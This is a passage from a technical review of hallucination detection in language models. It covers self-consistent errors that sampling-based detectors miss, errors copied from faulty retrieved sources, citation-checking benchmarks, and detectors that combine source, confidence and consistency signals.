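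Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Because this overlap was so small, Tan and colleagues ran each question and answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores.

Much of the gain seems to come from the size of the second model. On Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe of Llama 3.1 70B alone reached 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the original model no weight. Size doesn't explain all of the gain, though, because adding Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than the original model, still raised AUROC to 0.845.

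Self-consistent errors also become a larger share of all errors as models grow. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. By the identity, semantic entropy should then have a lower overall AUROC on better models. For example, its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ is 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. With those values, if a small model makes 100 self-consistent and 300 inconsistent errors, the overall AUROC is 0.78. If a larger model makes 100 of each, it is 0.67, although the detector is just as good on each kind of error.

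### How much of the gap comes from the grouping

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on the self-consistent errors, because the researchers had selected them for their agreement across samples. Sorting errors by the property a detector measures creates a gap in AUROC between the groups, even when the detector is worthless. Suppose a score is random, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for right and wrong answers alike. If we split the wrong answers at a score of 0.5, the AUROC is 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half, a gap of 0.5.

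In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what remains of the gap without this circularity. They drew three answers to each question from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame. They counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained the right one. They called the error a Ghost if at least two answers agreed, and Flickering otherwise. In one Ghost, a model said three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when the sport is football. Two matching answers out of three is a looser standard than 16 matching answers, so the Ghosts include errors that would vary with more sampling.

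Two of the four models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, generate text from left to right in the usual way. The other two, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, are diffusion models from 2025, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over many steps.

Disagreement among the three answers gave AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghosts and 0.80 to 0.96 for Flickering errors. But disagreement was almost the same quantity that defined the groups, with correlations between −0.94 and −1.00, and Darshan and colleagues treat this gap as a description rather than as evidence. They then kept the groups fixed and changed the score. Each row below gives the range of the gap, the AUROC for Flickering errors minus the AUROC for Ghosts.

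| Score | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the extracted answers | All four | 0.35–0.46 |
| Difference in wording between whole responses | All four | 0.13–0.29 |
| Difference in meaning between whole responses | All four | 0.08–0.26 |
| Difference in wording, on separate samples | LLaDA | 0.07–0.31 |
| Difference in meaning, on separate samples | LLaDA | 0.02–0.29 |
| How a single response took shape | LLaDA and Dream | 0.04–0.16 |

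The differences in wording and meaning between whole responses are still measures of consistency, and they come from the same three responses that defined the groups. For the rows on separate samples, the researchers drew 18 responses per question, used nine to sort the errors and scored the other nine. The gap remained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly disappeared on PopQA. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 questions per dataset.

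The last row is the strictest test. Its classifier used only one response, and its inputs were when the diffusion model settled on each token of the answer and how confident it was at the time. The gap was about 0.1 on all three datasets for LLaDA. For Dream it was positive on all three, but statistically significant only on PopQA. Ghosts had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79 on this score, so they are harder to detect than other errors, but not impossible. About 0.1 is therefore a better estimate than 0.4 of how much harder it is to detect repeated errors with a signal that doesn't itself measure agreement. The token probabilities, P(True) and probes in Tan and colleagues' experiment also avoid the circularity, and their gaps were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

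Whether an error repeats depends on the model, not just the question. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of errors for Qwen, LLaDA and Llama, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. Among 347 questions that both diffusion models got wrong, LLaDA's error was a Ghost and Dream's was Flickering on 181, and the reverse was true on only 17. Asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

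An overall AUROC can depend more on the mix of errors than on the detector. On TriviaQA, 77.4% of LLaDA's errors were Ghosts. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.506 on these and 0.963 on the rest. The weighted average is 0.609, which is the overall AUROC the researchers report. If 30% of the errors were Ghosts, as they were for Dream on the same questions, the same two AUROCs would average 0.82.

The shares depend on the test for whether two answers match. When Darshan and colleagues required each answer to entail the other, instead of comparing the words, the shares ranged from 7% to 56% rather than from 16% to 77%. Dream still had the smallest share on every dataset, and the gaps in wording and meaning all stayed positive.

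### Why recalibration cannot recover these errors

Recalibration gives a repeated error the same score as a right answer on which all samples agree. In the example with 200 wrong answers, all 700 answers with zero entropy get a score of 10%, and the other 300 get 43%. A reviewer who wanted to catch the 70 repeated errors would have to check all 700.

In the Brier score, uncertainty is 0.16 and discrimination is 0.023, so the recalibrated score is 0.137. A second signal that perfectly separated the 70 errors from the 630 right answers would lower it to 0.074. That reduction is an upper limit, but the probes show that some of it is achievable. A model's activations contain information about self-consistent errors that its repeated answers do not, so part of what looks like irreducible uncertainty is grouping loss.

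LLaDA is an extreme case because its confidence in its own answers did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, its mean confidence was 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.50 on all three datasets, and the ECE was between 0.52 and 0.72. Recalibration could bring the ECE close to zero, but only by setting the confidence of nearly every answer to the base rate of correct answers.

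### Four cells and their blind spots

A model can repeat the same error with low token probabilities, or give a different wrong answer each time with high confidence. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) therefore sorts errors by both consistency and confidence into four cells, whose initials form its name.

| Cell | Samples agree | Token confidence | Signals that should catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | High | Consistency, judge |
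| Entrenched | Yes | High | Judge only |
| Confabulation | No | Low | Consistency, confidence, judge |
| Knotted | Yes | Low | Confidence, judge |

The entries for consistency and confidence follow from the definitions. For example, a consistency signal cannot flag an error that was put in its cell because the samples agree. The substantive claims are that a judge model can catch the errors these signals miss, as long as it doesn't share the first model's misconceptions, and that particular kinds of question produce particular kinds of error.

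To test them, Chauhan had Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Chauhan scored the answers with fifteen signals: six measures of consistency, five measures of confidence and four judges. For each model and dataset, Chauhan used the best signal of each type to represent that type, with the cut-off that gave the highest balanced accuracy.

The test of the judges uses wrong answers on which the judge and the consistency signal disagree. The consistency signal flags an answer when the samples differ, so in these cases the judge caught the error if the samples agree and missed it if they differ. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, 72% of the disagreements were in the Entrenched and Knotted cells, as the map predicts. But for GPT-4o on PopQA, 70% were in the Confabulation cell, and for Gemini on TriviaQA, roughly 80% were.

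Chauhan counts the GPT-4o result as strong support for the map. It looks more like evidence against relying on the judge, because the consistency signal caught these errors and the judge missed them. For Gemini on TriviaQA, such errors make up about 40% of all the wrong answers, though there were only 84 wrong answers in total. These judges missed many errors that the consistency signal found, even though that signal costs less to run and a judge may in principle be able to catch any type of error.

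The other test compares the cells with labels from outside the detectors. The map predicts Entrenched answers for unanswerable questions and questions about famous subjects, Entrenched or Knotted answers for adversarial questions, and Confabulation for questions about obscure subjects. The largest cell matched the prediction in all twelve combinations of label and model. When the cut-offs came from separate data, it matched in eleven.

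This is weaker support than it seems, because the counts include right answers as well as wrong ones. A right answer about a famous person is usually consistent and confident, so it falls in the Entrenched cell even though it isn't an error. Only Llama-3-8B's answers differed clearly between famous and moderately famous subjects. For GPT-4o and Gemini on unanswerable questions, the chosen consistency signal was effectively constant, so every response fell in one of the two cells for agreement. Chauhan does not report an AUROC for each cell, which would have tested the map more directly.

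On TriviaQA, the best signal of each type had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini. That fits the finding that larger models' remaining errors are more often self-consistent. Labelling mistakes could also contribute to the gap. The grading program marks an answer wrong unless it contains the reference answer, so it can count correct answers in unexpected wording as errors. When a model is right more than 80% of the time, a few such answers make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

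### Unanswerable questions

In Chauhan's study, the models gave a definite answer to 88% to 93% of the questions in SelfAware, which have no known answer, and all three types of signal fell to around chance. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 signals had AUROCs below 0.5. P(True) dropped from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331. Combining signals did not help, and AUROCs stayed between 0.41 and 0.61 for every model and combination tried. A probe of Llama-3-8B's final layer did no better, though a probe of an earlier layer reached 0.63.

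Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot and argues that signals based on a model's output must fail here, because the model produces the same confident, invented answer each time and the judge lacks the same knowledge. That consistent confidence explains why the invented answers look safe, but AUROC also depends on how the correct responses score. On these questions, a response counts as correct only if it contains a phrase such as "I don't know". Such responses tend to look uncertain, and a model asked whether "I don't know" is true may well answer no. That would explain why P(True) did worse than guessing.

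So the comparison differs from the group-wise design, where every group of errors faces the same confident right answers. "Universal" is also too strong, because a detector that searched for the grader's list of phrases would have an AUROC of 1. Chauhan's practical advice doesn't depend on this point. Sending unanswerable questions to a refusal or a document search before scoring, as Chauhan recommends, is sensible if a system can recognise them.

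### Changing the prompt instead of the sample

An answer can be stable across samples of one prompt and still change when someone rewords the question. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured this with multiple-choice questions. They shuffled the options or the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text. They called an answer prompt-agnostic if two random versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice.

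On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% right under every version of the prompt, even though Llama 2 changed its choice at least once on 61% of the questions and Llama 3 on 31%.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether detectors respond to this kind of stability or to correctness. For each of 16 models, from GPT-J (2021) to Llama 3 (2024), they compared a detector's average scores for right and wrong answers, and for stable and unstable ones. Using four detectors on three datasets gave twelve tests of each comparison. Scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in eleven tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six. None of those six was on TruthfulQA, where errors tend to be common misconceptions that a model repeats however it is asked.

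The researchers conclude that detectors measure consistency and not correctness. Saying that they measure consistency more than correctness would be closer to the evidence, because correctness did show up in six tests. These results also cannot be converted into AUROCs, because a significance test on averages shows how regularly a difference appears across models, not how well a detector separates individual answers.

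Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use rewording to sort the errors themselves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version brought the right answer, they labelled the original error a semantic illusion, since the model could evidently produce the fact. If none did, the error was expressed uncertainty when the model admitted doubt in at least one version, and a confabulation when it never did. (Their confabulations never turn into right answers, whereas Chauhan uses the word for answers that vary from sample to sample.)

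The mix of errors changed greatly when the model was allowed to decline. When the model was instructed only to answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The next table gives the average share of errors that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

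| Error type | Answer-only instructions | With an option to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34% | 50% |
| Semantic illusion | 36% | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23% | 31% |

In the column for answer-only instructions, detectors missed persistent errors no more often than errors that rewording could fix. This need not contradict the other experiments, because confabulations in this sense include cases where the model knows nothing about a question and guesses differently in each version, which a consistency signal should catch. When the model can decline to answer, it expresses uncertainty in most of these cases. The detectors missed half of the small group of errors that it still asserted.

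Signals based on activations did best on confabulations, and those based on the model's own statements of doubt did worst. Kim and colleagues tested only two to four methods for each type of signal, and miss rates varied widely between methods. They also report miss rates rather than AUROCs, and a detector can lower its miss rate by flagging more answers, including correct ones.

### Reasoning modes

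Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and answered without a long chain of reasoning first. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested newer models from the Qwen3, Olmo-3 and Gemma-3 families, but even these date from 2025, so the shares of hard errors given here should not be read as estimates for current models.

Qwen3 has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, which makes it possible to compare a model with itself. Althoubi did this for versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight answers to each question. If $n$ of the answers are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, then the chance that two of the wrong answers match is

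$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if five of eight answers are wrong, and those five are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, $C$ is 6/20, or 0.3. Turning on reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons, typically by 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model.

Reasoning also leaves fewer and harder problems unsolved, and harder problems might lead to the same wrong answer in either mode. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. $C$ was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12. Most of these differences are not individually significant, so the evidence is that all nine are in the same direction.

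With reasoning on, detection was only modestly worse. The AUROC of agreement among the answers fell by 0.02 to 0.06 but stayed between 0.80 and 0.94. The share of problems on which most of the answers were wrong dropped from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning made errors more alike but also much rarer, so a user may well face fewer undetected errors in total, even though a larger share of all errors is hard to detect.

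Adding confidence did not make up for the errors that agreement missed. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the eight answers by confidence before taking a vote, on eight models (counting Qwen3 with and without reasoning separately) and five datasets. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had p-values below 0.05, but chance alone could produce as many as 14.

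This null result concerns choosing an answer, which is a different task from flagging one. Weighting can change a vote only when confidence differs between answers to the same problem. If a model gives all eight answers to an easy problem the same high confidence, and all eight answers to a hard one the same low confidence, its confidence ranks the problems well but cannot change either vote. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, so the tests had little power to find a difference.

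In another experiment, Althoubi used MATH-500 to fit a detector that combined six signals: agreement, a probe, token entropy, token probability, response length and the number of hedging words. On the other four datasets, its AUROC was on average 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone. The difference varied by model, from 0.039 worse to 0.030 better, and five of the eight models did worse. Other combinations of signals have worked better, particularly those with access to a source.

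Calibration carried over between models even less well than ranking. A combination fitted on Gemma-3 and applied to Olmo-3 had an AUROC of 0.837, against 0.870 for one fitted on Olmo-3 itself. Its ECE was 0.343, against 0.097 for the one fitted on Olmo-3.

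## Experiments on errors that agree with their source

An answer that copies a mistake from a retrieved page, like "Toronto" in the earlier example, is a correctly sourced error. It passes a source check, and a more accurate check would pass it with higher confidence. Several experiments show where these errors come from and which signals fail to detect them.

### Four combinations

*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student essay that calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. Adding a second essay that gets the nationality right gives all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful and factual or nonfactual.

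| Nationality in the essay | Nationality in the model's summary | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| American | American | Yes | No |
| American | Chinese | No | Yes |
| Chinese | American | No | No |

A perfect source signal would flag both unfaithful summaries, even though one of them is true. It would miss the false summary that copies the essay's mistake.

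Li, Zhang and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the model silently corrects the essay. A teacher who wants to see what the student wrote needs the mistakes left in. They found that larger models make such corrections more often, and that a simple instruction roughly halves the rate. In a system meant to give true answers, the same instruction could do harm, because some mistakes the model would have corrected would instead appear in its answers as correctly sourced errors.

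A signal can be very good at detecting whether a source supports a claim and still be a poor guide to whether the claim is true. On Llama 3B's long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues found that AlignScore detected unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.86 and an ECE of about 0.05. When they treated the same score as a probability of truth, its ECE was 0.40, largely because many true claims had no support in the passages. Among the unsupported claims, its AUROC for detecting false ones was 0.48, no better than guessing.

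### Three meanings of correct sourcing

People use "correctly sourced" to mean at least three things: that the cited document exists and is relevant, that the document supports the claim, or that the model correctly reports whether the content came from its prompt or its memory. A claim can meet any of these conditions and fail another.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks citations, describes a model that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that this question set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and is about SimpleQA, but it requires the questions to have answers that do not change over time. A check that only confirmed the reference exists would have passed the claim.

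A document can also support a claim that the model did not take from it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when a passage and the model's memory agree, the answer reads the same whichever one the model used. None of the three checks tests truth directly. A model that correctly reports copying "Toronto" from a travel page, for example, is still wrong about the capital of Canada.

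### How the errors arise

The simplest cause of these errors is a source that is wrong or out of date. Belikova and Rykov define factuality relative to what is known at a given time, so a document that was once right can support a claim that is false today. The source signal stays low because the claim matches the document, and confidence signals usually stay low too. A language model computes each token's probability from all the text before it, including the retrieved passage, so wording that repeats the passage becomes more probable whether or not it is true.

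Consistency signals fail for a related reason. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, writes the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as an average over the sets of passages $r$ that the retrieval system might return:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(y \mid x, r)\, p(r \mid x)$$

If the system returns nearly the same passages every time, one term dominates the sum. Each additional sample then redraws the model's tokens from almost the same evidence. Suppose a passage raises the probability of a false answer from 0.3 to 0.98. Five samples will all give that answer 90% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the passage.

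As in the Toronto example, the model's probability without the passage and a separate judge model can still signal such an error. Both depend on some model's memory, so neither helps much with recent or obscure facts.

A model can also give a wrong answer by picking the wrong item from a correct source. In Julka's example, the question is which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument, honours. The correct answer is Seti I. The retrieval system selected Ramesses II, whose temple is next door, and the model gave that answer in all five samples.

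Whether a source check catches this kind of error depends on what it compares. Julka's system turns documents into a graph of linked names and facts. One check looked for a path in the graph from the names in the question to the answer. It found a path because the two temples are closely linked, so it rated the answer low-risk. Another check used an entailment model to compare the answer with each retrieved passage and flagged the answer because the passages contradicted it.

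Across Julka's six test sets, all five samples agreed in meaning on 42% of the wrong answers from the graph system and 59% of those from ordinary passage retrieval. Julka treats these figures as upper limits on how often fixed retrieval is the cause, since a model can also repeat a mistake from memory. Checks of the passages and the graph still flagged most of these errors.

Consistency signals can still help detect errors in answers that pass a source check. Fadeeva and colleagues split Llama 3B's short answers by whether AlignScore was above or below 0.5. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 in both groups, while AlignScore's own AUROC among the answers above 0.5 was 0.61. The passages came from Wikipedia and were probably mostly correct, so many of the errors in that group may have been wrong items taken from correct passages. Semantic entropy can detect such errors when a passage mentions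 several candidates, because different samples can pick different ones.

Third, a claim can go further than its source, like the one about the best time to harvest chestnuts. That claim has an AlignScore of 0.61, so it would pass at a cut-off of 0.5. More than 40% of the claims in Fadeeva and colleagues' long answers had an AlignScore between 0.1 and 0.9.

Averaged confidence signals tend to miss an overstatement because most of the claim's words follow the source. If nineteen of a claim's twenty tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the one that overstates the source has 0.2, the length-normalised probability is 0.88, compared with 0.95 if all twenty had a probability of 0.95. A signal based on the least probable token would respond more strongly. Consistency signals respond if the exaggeration appears in only some samples, but not if the model draws the same unwarranted conclusion every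 time.

### Rewriting the retrieved passages

To test the effect of wrong sources, Fadeeva and colleagues had Llama 3B answer questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, PopQA and Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages in each prompt. In one version, they replaced half of the passages with unrelated ones. In the other, they had GPT-4o rewrite half of the passages to include plausible false details, such as a different date, person or place.

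They graded each signal by its prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, which measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most doubtful answers. In the thousand-answer example, withholding the 200 answers with a score of 0.9 raises the accuracy of the rest from 80% to 91%. Withholding 200 answers at random would leave it at 80%, and a perfect detector would raise it to 100%. PRR makes the same comparison across many rejection rates. If $A$ is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers withheld, then

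$$PRR = \frac{A_{\text{detector}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. A negative value means the signal tends to reject right answers before wrong ones.

Researchers compute PRR in slightly different ways. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) replaces each rejected answer with a correct one and follows the curve to the end. For answers that are simply right or wrong, PRR then equals $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$, which is 0.66 for the thousand-answer detector. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) averages over the answers that remain and stops once half have been rejected, because few real systems could reject more than that. The same detector then has a PRR of 0.62. Fadeeva and colleagues also stop at half.

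The table gives the average PRR over the four question sets.

| Signal | Original passages | Half unrelated | Half rewritten with false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.207 | 0.234 | −0.028 |
| Probability without the passages | 0.247 | 0.220 | 0.412 |
| Sequence probability with the passages | 0.454 | 0.489 | 0.374 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.447 |

Unrelated passages did not make AlignScore perform worse, presumably because they seldom support a wrong answer to the question. False details made it about as good as rejecting answers at random, because a wrong answer copied from a rewritten passage has as much support as a right answer copied from an intact one.

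The probability without the passages changed in the opposite direction. With the original passages, an answer that has a low probability without them is often right, because the passage supplied a fact the model hadn't learned. Such an answer is more likely to be a planted mistake when the passages have been rewritten. How useful this signal is therefore depends on how trustworthy the sources are, which a developer may not know in advance.

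Semantic entropy lost some of its power but still did better than the probability without the passages. Half of the passages were intact, so a prompt could contain both the true and the false version of a fact, and different samples could follow different versions. The result therefore need not conflict with the argument that samples agree when they share a false source. Semantic entropy would probably do much worse if every passage repeated the same false fact. The experiment also used only one small model. A larger model stores more facts, so its probability without the passages should be a better check.

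The paper's other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is misleading for the same result. AlignScore's area rose from 0.507 with unrelated passages to 0.659 with rewritten ones, although its ranking had become no better than random. A random ranking has an area about equal to the share of wrong answers, so the area probably rose because about two thirds of the answers were wrong once the passages contained false details.

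### Correctly sourced errors among the thousand answers

Suppose 80 of the 200 wrong answers in the thousand-answer example are correctly sourced, and the detector gives most of them low or moderate scores.

| Error score | Right answers | Correctly sourced errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 475 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 255 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 15 | 115 |
| All | 800 | 80 | 120 |

The AUROC is 0.649 for the correctly sourced errors and 0.948 for the others. Weighted by each group's share of the errors, 40% and 60%, these average to the overall AUROC of 0.828. A reviewer who checks every answer with a score of 0.9 catches only 19% of the correctly sourced errors, compared with 96% of the others. Of the 70 errors that get through, 65 are correctly sourced. These 65 include all 25 errors in the group the detector rates safest.

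Recalibration would leave each error in the same group. A new signal that identified all 80 correctly sourced errors and nothing else would lower the recalibrated Brier score from 0.1075 to 0.048. A signal that identified only the 120 other errors would lower it less, to 0.071, because the detector already gives most of those errors a high score.

### Real citations for unsupported claims

The thousand-answer figures are invented, and real rates depend on which source check an answer must pass. Fan and colleagues measured two of the checks separately. They asked models questions about law, research, medicine and coding, with two follow-up questions per conversation, and told them to cite a source for every factual claim. For law, research and medicine, an automated judge looked up the cited work, fetched the full text where it could, and decided whether the reference was correct and whether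 its content supported the claim.

The next table gives the results for research questions as percentages of claims. The last column shows claims whose reference is correct but does not support them, calculated by subtracting reference failures from the claims that failed either check.

| Model | Web search | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails | Correct reference, unsupported content |
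|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Off | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | On | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |

Web search eliminated most of the bad references. It also halved the share of Claude's claims that cited a real source that did not support them, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2. Such claims made up nearly nine tenths of GPT-5.2's remaining failures, so a reader who only checked that the cited papers exist would have caught few of them. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from the search results.

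Both models date from late 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates are not estimates for current systems. In a check of just over 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about references but only 88% of those about content.

Fan and colleagues count any ungrounded claim as a hallucination, so some of the failures may be true statements with poor citations. A claim passes if it accurately reports the cited paper, even if the paper is wrong. The benchmark therefore finds errors that checking whether the reference exists would miss, but not errors caused by a false source.

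For law and medicine, the paper reports only the combined rate, which is the share of claims that failed at least one check. With web search, this rate was 33% to 36% for legal claims and 29% to 49% for medical claims. Search lowered both medical rates sharply, but GPT-5.2's legal rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. The research results suggest that many of these failures involve citations to real sources that don't support the claim, but the combined rates are not enough to confirm this.

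A check that compares the claim with the source text can also miss unsupported content. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people had marked the unsupported or false passages in a text. The 6,461 texts include summaries, translations, biographies and answers to questions. Huang and Lane gave GPT-5-mini each text with its source or with retrieved evidence, and asked it to find the unsupported or false passages. It found 7,542 of the 10,066 marked passages (75%) at least in part.

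They then had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 missed passages by cause. It attributed 64% to labelling errors by the human annotators, 14% to overgeneralisation, 11% to unsupported details, 7% to misattribution and 3% to subjective language. Most of the genuine misses were therefore passages that went slightly beyond the source, like the chestnut claim, rather than plainly contradicting it.

If GPT-5.4's analysis is correct, only about 900 of the misses were real, or 9% of all marked passages. That figure is probably too low. No human verified the causes, and GPT-5.4 may overlook the same subtle differences as the smaller model in its family, then wrongly attribute the miss to an annotation error. It also examined only the missed passages, so the analysis does not show how many of the detected ones were mislabelled. Huang and Lane tested no consistency signals, so it is unclear whether repeated samples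 would have exposed the overgeneralisations.

The form of the source matters too. When the texts described structured records instead of summarising prose, AlignScore flagged 43% of the sentences with hallucinations, and only a quarter of the sentences it flagged had any. Huang and Lane suspect that its training included no structured records, so it flagged sentences that the records supported.

### Telling the prompt from memory

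In a conversation, a model's earlier replies become part of its prompt, including any mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. It would help if a detector, or the model, could distinguish content that came from a document or a user from content the model had produced.

Some of this information is present in a model's activations. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built prompts that left only one possible source for a name. If a model already knew the name, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise they left it in. Simple probes of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters distinguished recalled names from copied ones with F1 scores of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to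 0.68, so wording explains some, but not most, of the result.

The probes also helped to predict errors. When a question required memory and the passage was irrelevant, the error rate was up to about 70% higher if the probes indicated that the model had relied on the passage. When the answer was in the passage, the error rate was about 30% higher if they indicated that the model had relied on memory. But many answers were wrong even when the model had used the appropriate source. Such a probe could detect that a model has ignored its document, but it could not detect errors in the document itself.

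Asking the model where its content came from is less dependable. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a memory test from psychology for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. For some word pairs, the model received both words and had to repeat the second. For others, it received only the first word and made up the second. It then had to state whether the second word had been supplied or was its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

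When the question came straight after the word, the models recognised their own words every time. They made mistakes only on supplied words, mostly ones they had failed to copy correctly. When the questions came only after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, the models correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, most of which they attributed to the user. Telling them after each judgement whether it was right brought both rates to about 57%, leaving average accuracy unchanged.

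Word pairs are much simpler than factual claims, so these rates do not show how often a model would misreport the origin of a sentence in a long answer. The results still give reason for caution about using confidence to decide which reports to trust, because after the delay it depended mainly on which model was answering and hardly at all on whether the judgement was correct.

Llama 3.3 70B was good at telling its own words from the user's, but its confidence was a poor guide to which of its judgements were right. It was by far the best at the delayed task, and feedback in the shorter version raised its $d'$, a measure of separation that is zero for guessing, from 2.01 to 2.28. With the same feedback, the chance that a correct judgement had higher confidence than an incorrect one was 0.34, below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

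## Detectors that combine source, confidence and consistency signals

A source check misses a false claim copied from an inaccurate page, and a consistency check misses an error that appears in every sample. A detector that combines signals can catch both kinds of error if another signal responds to the error and the combining rule lets that signal change the result.

### Either/or and both/and rules

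The simplest combined detectors turn each signal into a yes-or-no alarm. An OR rule flags an answer if any alarm goes off, and an AND rule flags it only if they all do. When the signals are error scores instead, taking the highest score works like the OR rule, and taking the lowest works like the AND rule.

Suppose a source check and a consistency check each miss 30% of wrong answers and falsely flag 10% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. The either/or rule, which flags an answer if at least one check flags it, misses 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the wrong answers and flags 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the right ones. The both/and rule, which requires both checks to flag it, misses 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the wrong answers and flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, either/or flags 182 wrong answers and 152 right ones, while both/and flags 98 wrong answers and 8 right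 ones.

Neither rule uses the source signal well for finding false claims. A both/and rule that includes an accurate source check can never flag a correctly sourced error, whatever the other signals show. An either/or rule flags every unsupported claim, true or not. In Llama 3B's long answers, where most claims were unsupported but few were false, this rule would flag at least ten claims for every false one in the text.

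A gated rule uses one signal to decide which other signal to use. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tests such a rule for systems that reveal only text and token probabilities. The rule uses semantic entropy when the samples disagree and a classifier trained on token probabilities when they agree. This makes sense because semantic entropy cannot rank answers whose samples all agree. The study also tested a classifier that combines both kinds of signal, and found no method that was strongest everywhere.

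### Weighted averages with tuned weights

Bouchard and Chauhan average $K$ confidence scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\hat s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \hat s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

These detectors use the component weights that work best on a set of graded answers. One version chooses weights to maximise AUROC and sets a cut-off afterwards. Another chooses the weights and cut-off together to maximise F1. The components measure consistency, confidence and judge models' assessments, but not support from a source.

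The weighted average of the scorers was tested on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with weights tuned on four fifths of the answers and scored on the rest. For Gemini's answers, the average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six. Its F1 for recognising correct answers was clearly higher than the best single scorer's only on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems (0.62 against 0.58). It tied on two benchmarks and was lower on three, most of all on PopQA (0.49 against 0.53). The comparison is a little unfair to the average, because the best single scorer varied by benchmark and a developer would not know in advance which to pick. The main benefit of averaging here may be that it avoids a bad pick.

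Tuning for AUROC does nothing for calibration, so a developer who wants probabilities must still recalibrate the result.
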